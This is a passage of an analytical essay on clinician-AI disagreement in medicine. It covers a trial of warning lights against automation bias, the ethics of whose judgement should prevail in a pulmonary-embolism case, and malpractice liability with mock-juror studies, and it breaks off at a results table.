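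Qazi and colleagues, who ran the 2025 trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses, have since tested a warning against such errors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted on 2 June 2026. As in the first trial, physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The new trial had 72 physicians and used ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three cases, and only one group received the warning.

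The warning had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Beside each piece of advice, they saw a percentage and a coloured light, based on how confident three LLMs were that the advice was right. The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias* names the three as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, and gives the rule for the colours:

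- **Red:** the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average is at or above that level but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models give 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for instance, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. Two ratings of 100% and one of 99% would turn it orange. Much correct advice would therefore get an orange light, and the physician would learn most from whether the light was red.

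The abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias* reports that physicians with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points per case. This is the most direct evidence so far that something on the screen can protect doctors from wrong advice, and the randomised comparison makes it fairly persuasive. But the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The overall score also combines flawed and sound cases, so a physician who became more suspicious of all the advice might have done better on the flawed cases but worse on the others.

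The trial also cannot show which part of the warning worked, because physicians saw either both the accuracy figure and the traffic light or neither. This matters to hospitals because displaying one accuracy figure takes almost no extra work, whereas the traffic light needs three more LLM assessments for every recommendation. The wording of the figure may matter too, as it did in the earlier experiment with patterns of light and dark cells.

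### What if the warning is wrong?

The light can turn red over good advice, which may lead a doctor to reject the advice. It can also fail to turn red over bad advice, which may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked.

A warning light can falsely reassure doctors when it fails to turn red, and this can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a doctor rejects 70% of wrong advice with no warning light, 90% when the light is red, and 40% when the light is present but not red. If the light turns red for 80% of the errors, the doctor rejects 80% of them overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). If it turns red for only half, the doctor rejects 65%, which is worse than with no light. With these invented figures, the light has to catch more than 60% of the errors to be worth having.

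False alarms would be common even if the warning light were fairly accurate. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and the light turns red for 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the light would turn red for 80 that are wrong and 180 that are right. Doctors might start to ignore it, as they do many drug alerts.

The planted errors probably made the light look better than it would in practice. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, belongs to the same model family that produced the advice. In the trial, people had altered that advice to make it wrong, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it might never have made. In ordinary use, it would be checking mistakes from its own model family, a weakness already seen in ArgMed-Agents. The other two raters come from different companies, which should help, but they could share a gap in medical knowledge or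 lack the same fact about the patient.

An LLM's confidence may also stay high when a warning is needed most. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Maximin Lange, who tested LLMs on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes confident recommendations for patients whose circumstances were absent from the model's training data. These recommendations had the same confidence scores as those for textbook cases. If all three raters were this confident about unusual cases, the light would stay orange or even turn green for an unusual patient whose diagnosis was wrong.

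Researchers could measure how much physicians depend on the warning light by sometimes showing the wrong colour on purpose. If physicians reject good advice when the light is wrongly red and accept bad advice when it is wrongly green, they have shifted their reliance from the automated advice to the automated warning and are still not judging the case themselves.

### Testing argumentation

The clinical evidence for argumentation shows little more than that some physicians find short arguments easy to follow and plausible, and that some prefer fewer arguments. Systems that set out explicit arguments and attacks have had little testing with clinicians, and the studies of ArgMed-Agents and of the inquiry dialogue did not measure whether users caught wrong recommendations. Liedeker and colleagues note that most argumentation-based methods lack an agreed standard for judging the quality of their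 explanations.

Arguments may still work better than the explanations in the other experiments. A doctor can check an argument such as "the scan shows that she tolerates fluid" against the chart, whereas a heat map or a list of influential data contains no claim to contradict. Adding an objection and seeing the recommendation change also differs from reading an explanation. No trial has yet tested whether these advantages lead to better decisions.

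Such a trial could give three groups of physicians the same recommendations for the same patients. The first group would see only the recommendation. The second would also see the reasons for and against it in ordinary prose, and the third would see those reasons in a diagram of linked arguments that they could challenge. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit over the recommendation alone would come from the information, and the diagram and its calculations would add nothing. All three groups should work under realistic time pressure, since arguments take longer to read than a recommended dose.

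The trial would need errors that doctors do not spot at once, preferably ones the system made on its own. Some should be visible in the arguments, such as relying on a scan taken before the patient received three litres of fluid. Others should come from missing information, such as fluid lost through heavy sweating. Arguments may help doctors catch the first kind, but they may do harm with the second if a tidy diagram persuades doctors that nothing is missing. The cases should also have a clear right answer, which rules out many dosing decisions in sepsis unless an expert panel agrees that a particular dose is unacceptable.

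Researchers should also sometimes show physicians bad reasons for good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* kept the AI's insulin dose but shuffled the explanation, without telling the clinicians, so that each fact about the patient appeared with another fact's contribution to the dose. If physicians accept a dose as often with shuffled reasons as with sound ones, the reasons are not helping them judge it.

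The main result should be how often each group follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice, reported separately, along with the time taken and the likely harm from each mistake. Each group would need to make nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong advice that physicians reject. If every physician saw six wrong recommendations, each group would need about 65 physicians, or nearly 100 after allowing for some similarity between one person's decisions. The whole trial would need about 300 physicians, fewer than the 457 clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

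## Whose judgement should prevail when clinician and system disagree?

Experiments can measure how often physicians and AI systems are right, but who should make the final decision also depends on what a doctor owes a patient and what counts as a good result. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe three existing answers: the clinician should overrule the system, defer to it, or ask another doctor. They reject all three as general rules and propose a fourth approach.

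Their test is a hypothetical case, written with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

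Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but a clot this small may not need treatment, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. The patient is stable, and a bad experience with anticoagulants has left them worried about bleeding.

### The clinician should decide

The argument for the clinician has three premises about clinicians and one about authority:

1. The clinician can examine and talk to the patient, and so knows things that the system does not.
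2. The clinician can give reasons for a decision and change it when someone offers a better reason.
3. People can hold a clinician responsible for a decision, but they cannot hold software responsible.
4. Whoever decides about a patient's treatment should have this knowledge, give reasons and bear responsibility.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, argue mainly from responsibility. They give the physician a "prerogative to be wrong" when deciding against the system, but they still expect reasons. A physician who rejects a reasonable suggestion without giving any reasons has behaved as badly as one who dismisses a colleague's second opinion, even if she accepts full responsibility for the result. The paper contradicts itself about whether this shifts the burden of justification towards the physician. It does, because she has to explain a rejection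 but not an acceptance.

In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 medical students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm in a treatment decision. Only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

Dr Parker's responsibility for the decision does not show that her judgement should prevail, because she could answer for following PE-TER just as well as for rejecting it. Her knowledge of the patient is a better reason to let her decide, but it applies only when she knows something relevant that the system lacks. A specialist looking at the same image as the system may know nothing extra. In the ear study described earlier, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were usually wrong.

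Pozzi and colleagues also object that the rules giving humans the final say do not specify when to use it. They illustrate the danger with a crash on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, that seriously injured five people. It happened after someone overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that researchers have documented few comparable cases in medicine, and the ear study is more relevant than the crash.

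### The more accurate judge should decide

People go to a doctor to get better. If a system's decisions lead to better results than a doctor's, letting the doctor prevail harms some patients for the sake of the doctor's authority. So the more accurate judgement should prevail, whether it is the doctor's or the system's.

eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a JAMA article along these lines by authors including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make the results worse. Investors and executives may gain from this conclusion, just as doctors may gain from the opposite one. In a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians,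 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

According to Pozzi and colleagues, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch think that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will follow a system that judges it better than she does, but that doing so violates central principles of patient-centred medicine. Her practical know-how can excuse her for departing from the system's advice, but she has to justify the departure.

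Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often inflate claims about AI outperforming doctors. Their objection is becoming less convincing for written cases, because in several trials the model alone did at least as well as physicians working with it. But the physicians in those trials, unlike Dr Parker, had no patient to examine.

A more lasting difficulty is that a treatment decision, unlike a diagnosis, may not have one right answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that anticoagulants would cut this patient's chance of a serious new clot from 4% to 1% and raise the chance of a major bleed from 2% to 7%. For every 100 such patients, the drug would prevent three clots and cause five bleeds, so it would reduce the total harm only if a clot were more than about 1.7 times (5 ÷ 3) as bad as a bleed. Dr Parker and PE-TER could use the same figures and still recommend different treatments because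 they weight the two harms differently, and their records of past accuracy could not show which weighting is right.

Someone who favours accuracy could answer that the patient should decide how much each possible outcome matters, and the system should calculate which option is best on that basis. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves questions of value to the patient. The case for deferring to the more accurate judge is therefore strongest for diagnoses and predictions.

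### A disagreement should bring in another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. The physician needs to do nothing more if the system confirms their diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the system contradicts it. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment.

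Kempt and Nagel argue that a colleague's disagreement is useful because two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both realise that they need more evidence. The doctors can also share responsibility for the result. An AI system can do neither, so its disagreement serves as a warning, and only another person can help the doctor resolve it.

Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies in an accident before explaining it. They think the physician must not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. They seem right about responsibility, but the conflicting diagnosis would still give a careful physician good reason to doubt her own.

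**Is the system a peer?** Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally competent to judge a question. On one well-known view, learning that a peer disagrees should make you less confident, because your peer is as likely to be right. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that applies this idea to clinicians and algorithms by averaging the probabilities that each gives to every possible diagnosis. If a dermatologist thinks a mole has a 20% chance of being cancer and the system gives it 70%, the combined figure is 45%. The dermatologist would still think the mole was probably harmless, but would have a much stronger reason to do a biopsy.

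Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discuss a similar case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with about the same confidence. They suggest that deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable, especially for a novice, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also warn that a doctor cannot properly assess how reliable an opaque system is. *The Deception of Certainty* links such conflicts to the familiar philosophical problem of a novice who has to choose between two experts.

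Kempt and Nagel deny that the system is a peer, because it finds patterns in data and does not respond to reasons. LLMs have weakened this argument. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 generated critiques of the physicians' diagnoses, which resembles an exchange of reasons. However, the reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its answer, and an LLM still cannot bear responsibility.

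**Some conflicts need only a correction.** Kempt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, using imaginary patients who may have breast cancer:

- **Mistake:** The physician copies a patient's earlier treatment wrongly from the file, while the system gets it right.
- **Malfunction:** The system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no symptoms.
- **Meaningful disagreement:** The physician finds no cancer and the system detects an early stage, but she can understand how it reached that result and is not certain enough to dismiss it.

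These categories are useful once someone has found the cause, but a physician often won't know at first which kind of conflict she faces. Pozzi and colleagues' own case may be a malfunction. They suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with other stable and generally healthy people, yet this patient has kidney disease and has bled before. If PE-TER ignored that history, Dr Parker has found an error and does not need a colleague's permission to reject the recommendation.

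Suppose a physician and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease. The physician diagnoses 80% correctly and the system 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 720 patients and both are wrong on 20, so they disagree on the other 260. A second physician who is also right 80% of the time would settle 208 of these disagreements correctly, for a total of 928 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 from the system alone.

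But doctors with similar training may find the same cases difficult. If the second physician is right about only half the patients the first got wrong, and 87.5% of the rest, her overall accuracy is still 80%. The total then falls to 880, and the hospital would have done better to follow the system. The rule also requires 260 second opinions and misses the 20 patients for whom the physician and the system agree on a wrong answer. Pozzi and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call such agreement "false confirmation" and warn that it can make a clinician more confident in a wrong decision.

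Pozzi and colleagues also worry that a second opinion would delay urgent treatment. This is unconvincing in their own case, because the patient is stable and Dr Parker plans to wait. Their better objection is that the second doctor might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Dr Parker would then have to choose between three plans, still without a rule for doing so.

### Treating disagreement as information

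Pozzi and colleagues reject four assumptions that they say the other approaches share: that someone must resolve every disagreement, that resolving it means deciding whose authority counts, that agreement is unproblematic, and that disagreement makes the clinician and the system opponents. They are particularly suspicious of authority, which they define as the power to give others a reason to set their own evidence aside. They argue that neither Dr Parker nor PE-TER should have that power, since each has evidence that the other lacks.

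They recommend finding out what the disagreement is about. It may be about the evidence, because PE-TER has the scan while Dr Parker has also seen the patient. It may be about how much weight to give an old bleed. Or it may be about values, since both recommendations are cautious but guard against different dangers. Depending on the answer, Dr Parker could look for more evidence, repeat a test, change a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. She might also choose a short course of anticoagulants, which is less likely to cause bleeding than the full treatment.

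This approach partly continues earlier work. Kempt and colleagues described conflict as an opportunity, quoting the philosopher John Dewey's remark that it is "the gadfly of thought". A talk announced in Columbia University's *When clinical judgment and AI predictions point in different directions* likewise treats disagreement as an inevitable and revealing part of working with AI.

Somebody still has to decide whether the patient gets the drug tonight. In Pozzi and colleagues' account, Dr Parker makes every decision. Their proposal is good advice about how a clinician should think, but it leaves the decision to her without arguing that it should be hers. They also conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable, which doesn't help a hospital that needs a default when there is no time left for discussion.

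A physician who may replace a recommendation may replace it with something in between, such as the short course, and nothing in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act prevents this. Pozzi and colleagues, however, present the short course as something that a simple right to overrule would not seem to allow. A compromise is also not always better, and the case contains no evidence that a short course would suit this patient better than the full treatment or none. With some diagnoses there is no middle option. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent problem in the gut. Another test might show which one the patient has.

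### The same patient under each approach

| Who or what should prevail | What happens to the patient | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Close monitoring and no drug | Dr Parker finds that she has no good reason to reject PE-TER's advice |
| The more accurate judge | No answer, because Pozzi and colleagues assume that PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians | Evidence that one of them does better with patients like this |
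| A second physician | Either plan, or a third | Agreement between Dr Parker and PE-TER, in which case nobody would ask for a second opinion |
| The source of the disagreement | Further checks and a discussion, perhaps followed by a short course | Whether they disagree about evidence, its weight or values |

Suppose instead that PE-TER had a much better record than physicians with small clots in patients who had bled before, and that Dr Parker's only reason to reject its advice was a feeling that the patient would be fine. The accuracy argument would favour the full dose. Kempt and colleagues would still let Dr Parker decide, but they would expect a better reason than that, so on their view too she should probably give the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues would take her feeling more seriously, because they count an experienced clinician's trained "gut feeling" as knowledge. Whether they are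 right depends on how often such feelings have been correct, which someone would have to measure.

### Can the clinician be the safeguard?

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), criticises the usual arrangement on practical grounds. In its example, an endocrinologist sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may receive unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, treatment is delayed and she may be liable.

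Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that clinicians can act as a safeguard only if they have the time and the means to catch errors. Clinicians are already working at the limits of their time and attention, and they cannot see how an opaque algorithm reached its output. Asking them to approve that output therefore makes them responsible for the system's safety without enabling them to ensure it. The researchers conclude that relying on clinicians' approval shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and does not give patients a dependable failsafe.

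Experiments support this conclusion, if "failsafe" means something that rarely fails. Intensive care physicians stopped most extreme overdoses, but doctors in other studies accepted many plausible errors. The thyroid example is a less convincing case of a doctor who cannot check the system's advice. The endocrinologist can examine the nodule, and a biopsy could provide more evidence, even though she can't inspect the algorithm. A doctor who receives a risk score calculated from hundreds of items in a patient's record is much less able to check it.

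The BMJ article also overstates what regulators ask for. It includes the European Union among those recommending that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

Several alternatives would reduce the burden on the individual clinician. Pozzi and colleagues mention Durán and Jongsma's indicators of reliability, which help a clinician judge whether to believe an output without understanding the algorithm. An endocrinologist might learn, for example, how often the tool had been right about nodules like this one. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers using standardised models to settle disagreements, which would be fast and consistent but could miss what is particular to the patient. It also considers review by a second physician, which brings in human expertise but uses more resources. The JAMA article goes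 further and proposes letting AI work alone on some tasks.

According to eMarketer, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, defended the clinician's role in response to the JAMA article, arguing that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgement and intuition. His argument explains why patients need doctors, but it does not show that doctors can catch a system's errors.

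Kempt and colleagues' argument from responsibility is stronger because it does not assume that physicians are good at catching errors. Someone has to decide, explain the decision to the patient and answer for it, even if other people check the software. But if a hospital keeps a clinician involved for that reason, it cannot also count her signature as proof that the system is safe.

### What may the patient decide?

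*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably choose between rival authorities when they are not equipped to assess either. It leaves the decision with the clinician as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to put the patient's interests first. This is persuasive when the question is whether a scan shows a clot, but much less so when the question is whether five extra bleeds are worse than three extra clots. Patients can answer the second question without knowing anything about algorithms. In the earlier example, a patient who thinks a clot is three times as bad as a bleed should want the anticoagulants, and one who thinks the two are equally bad should not.

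A system can hide this choice. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a new paternalism in which the "computer knows best". It reports that most algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, although a patient may prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. The AI Clinician in the sepsis case, for example, was trained to maximise survival. Doctors can impose their values too. If Dr Parker's patient feared another clot most, the doctor's decision to withhold the drug would be as paternalistic as PE-TER's recommendation of it to the patient who fears bleeding.

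The German medical students were divided about giving patients this choice. Only 30.5% agreed that the patient should decide whose judgement to follow, and the middle half of their answers spanned five points of a nine-point scale. Some students may have thought this meant asking a patient to judge a technical dispute. The result might have been different if the survey had asked whether patients should choose between the two treatments.

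To give informed consent, the patient needs to know that there is a clot, what the options are and what each one risks. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the disagreement about treatment also gives Dr Parker a duty of transparency and monitoring. Philosophers dispute whether a doctor must always disclose that she used AI. The case for disclosure is stronger when the AI disagrees with her, because the patient might otherwise think that the evidence clearly favours her plan.

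Telling the patient offers only limited protection. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call for bioethics to separate respect for a patient's autonomy from the duties to do good and to be fair. A patient who signs a form mentioning PE-TER has exercised some autonomy, but the signature does not make PE-TER reliable. The American College of Physicians has published a position paper on what the individual clinician owes the individual patient when using AI. According to epocrates, its first position is that AI must support the patient-physician relationship and not weaken it.

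**Asking the doctor to follow the system.** As in the aspirin example, a patient may refuse a drug but can't normally insist on one. Here, though, the guidelines allow either plan. If the patient understands the risk of bleeding and still wants the full dose, Dr Parker would need a stronger reason to refuse than her own preference for waiting. If PE-TER had overlooked the earlier bleed, the patient's request would carry much less weight, because it would be based on a mistake that Dr Parker ought to explain.

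A patient could ask Dr Parker not to use the PE-TER system, and she could usually agree if she can provide good care without it. But once she has seen its recommendation, she can't forget it. If it alerted her to a danger she had missed, she should tell the patient, whatever the patient thinks of AI.

A patient who trusts neither the clinician nor the system can ask for another doctor. Kempt and Nagel point out that patients already request second opinions to check a diagnosis, and suggest that an AI system could provide some of these. If the system confirmed the diagnosis, the patient might be reassured, and no second physician would have to spend time on the case. If it didn't, the patient would see a second physician.

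## Who answers for the harm when a decision goes wrong?

Dr Parker can weigh PE-TER's advice, ask a colleague, talk to the patient and still choose a treatment that does harm. A patient who wants compensation then has to find somebody with a legal duty to pay it. In the sepsis case, if the physician accepts 250 ml/h of fluid and the patient's lungs fill, the physician, the hospital that installed the screen or the company that built the software could be liable, each under different rules.

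### Negligence

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, patients have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Doctors clearly owe a duty to their own patients, so disputes are usually about breach and causation.

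A breach means falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. A decision can therefore be wrong without being negligent. Under the English rule in *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, although a court can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. US courts traditionally asked what doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would do (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Experts disagree so much about fluid in sepsis that 100 and 250 ml/h might both pass either test.

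In the United States, a jury usually decides whether there was a breach, after hearing from experts each side has hired. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the question.

A claim can fail even when the breach is obvious, because the patient or family usually has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 40% of patients like this one die on the right dose and 50% on the wrong one. Of every 100 patients on the wrong dose, 50 die, but 40 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the dose caused any one death is 10 in 50, or 20%, so on those figures the family loses. If statistics are the only evidence, a family could win only if the wrong dose more than doubled the risk of death. Other evidence, such as a lung scan, might link the patient's death to the dose more directly. Some US states compensate patients for a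 lost chance of recovery, which English courts have refused to do in medical cases.

Software that gives thousands of patients slightly worse treatment could therefore kill many people without anyone being able to win a case over it.

### The hospital and the developer

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for breaching its own duties, such as providing safe equipment and adequate staff. Many US physicians are independent contractors, which complicates the first kind of claim. Under the second, a hospital that buys the sepsis system without testing it on local patients, or never checks how it performs, could be negligent even if the physician did nothing wrong. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, argues that if doctors cannot be expected to assess an AI tool's safety, somebody in the hospital's procurement team surely owes that duty to both doctor and patient.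 The case against a hospital would also be stronger if its rules made staff act on the software's output, as they did for the nurse in Nevada whose charge nurse told him to give fluid to a dialysis patient.

The developer is mainly exposed to product liability claims. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, which lawyers call strict liability, although US courts often judge designs and warnings by tests that resemble negligence. One wrong dose doesn't prove a defect, because a system that makes 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 may still be safer than the doctors. The patient has to show that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect or, in many US states, that a safer design was feasible. The sepsis system's failure to account for fluid lost through the skin might count as a defect if the developer could easily have asked nurses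 to enter an estimate.

In England and Wales, the patient may be unable to claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Phillips reports that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The Act would cover AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge. It would therefore probably not cover the sepsis software if it displays doses on a screen, but would if a manufacturer builds it into an infusion pump, even if the dose and the injury were identical. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the subject.

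US developers have a further defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether to use the product. A developer that told the hospital its system has no data on fluid lost through the skin could argue that the physician should have allowed for this. The defence fails if the developer knew about the problem and did not disclose it.

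The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a bad design. It also assumes the doctor can act on what the manufacturer discloses. A drug leaflet might list kidney disease as a danger, which a doctor can test for, but a warning that software "may be inaccurate in some patients" doesn't identify any condition she could check.

### Who is exposed in each of the four outcomes

These rules treat right and wrong advice very differently, depending on whether the physician followed it:

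| Outcome | Physician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | Little to answer for, even if the patient dies | Little to answer for | Little to answer for |
| Right advice rejected | Negligent if a competent physician would have followed it or checked further | Answers for an employee's negligence, and for its own if it left no time to read the advice | Very little, because the software was right |
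| Wrong advice followed | Negligent if a competent physician would have caught the error | Answers for an employee's negligence, and for its own if it bought or monitored the system carelessly | Liable if the product was defective or the warnings were inadequate |
| Wrong advice rejected | Little to answer for if the replacement was sound | Little to answer for | Usually no claim, because the advice did no harm |

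A physician can be liable for following an AI system's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice, while the developer faces serious legal risk only when the advice is wrong and someone follows it. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, warned in a 2026 paper that this could leave clinicians "in a bind".

In principle, a physician who takes reasonable care is not negligent, however the case turns out. But it is difficult to convince people that the care was reasonable when they already know the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. An AI flag makes this harder because it proves that the system pointed out the abnormality at the time.

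A physician may have to defend even a correct override. If he rejects a dangerous dose that the system recommended and the patient dies an hour later, the log will record that he overruled the system. Her family's lawyer may argue that the system was right, and the physician will need his notes to show why the dose was dangerous.

### Very few real cases

Courts have settled little of this. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Many malpractice claims settle before trial and so produce no ruling. Phillips says that doctors, hospitals and manufacturers in England don't yet know what standard of care they will have to meet. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, a 2025 WHO survey of its European region found only four countries with liability standards for AI errors.

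In an Alabama wrongful death claim over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). This means the doctor's authority protects the company, which can promise accurate software in its marketing and then argue in court that the doctor was responsible. But the decision concerned one contract in one state and binds few other courts. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was talking about AI in general, however, and *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) found courts reluctant to hold developers of medical software liable.

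More cases will probably come. Berlin found in 1995 that the time between a new imaging technology's introduction and the first lawsuit over it in Cook County, Illinois, had shrunk from more than ten years for ultrasound to eight for CT and four for MRI.

### The same missed bleed, with and without AI

Researchers have no verdicts to study, so they have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report of 23 November, describes a series of these experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. The report's main figures come from a 2025 study in NEJM AI.

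More than 1,300 people took part in that study, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers wrote two cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one about a radiologist who missed lung cancer. They randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Some heard nothing about it, while others heard that an AI system had found the abnormality or had missed it too, with or without the system's error rate. These are the results for the brain bleed:

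| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Compared with having no AI, an AI that caught the bleed raised the share of people who sided with the patient by about 17 points. An AI that missed it lowered that share by only about six points, which could be chance in groups of this size. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

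Bernstein's explanation is that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. This makes sense when the AI has raised an alarm, because a juror who knows that most alarms are false can see why a doctor might dismiss one. When the AI also missed the bleed, jurors may have a different reason for sympathy. If the AI's negative results are rarely wrong, they may infer that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

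A hospital's records of how often its AI system is wrong could help defend its doctors. For example, a jury that heard about the false alarms from Epic's sepsis model might be more forgiving of a physician who ignored one of its alerts.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters, in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes it in detail. In the study's scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, and orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug, and the bleeding causes irreversible brain damage.

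The researchers randomly assigned 282 adults to one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants were told that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. With the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. With the double reading, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33, calculated from these counts).

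The second reading did not help the patient, but it persuaded many participants that the radiologist had been careful. Still, 53% sided with the patient, close to the 56% who did so in the earlier study when there was no AI, so the AI gave the radiologist no advantage. Reading twice seems only to remove the penalty for disagreeing with an AI that was right.

A hospital that adopted double reading for legal protection might not get it in other cases. Nobody knows whether double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality. It also creates a record of what the radiologist first thought. If he wrote "possible bleed" and changed it to "no bleed" after the AI cleared the scan, the patient's lawyer would have written proof that he gave up a correct answer. Double reading also takes time, and Bettelheim asks whether doctors can find it.

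### Does following the advice protect a doctor?

Tobia and colleagues studied treatment decisions rather than missed abnormalities, with 2,000 US adults in March 2020. In their case, which legal scholars had invented, a physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an approved AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

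Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples of US and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint. Higher scores mean less risk of liability. (The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which must be 6.07.)

| The AI's advice | Response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
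|---|---|---|---|---|---|
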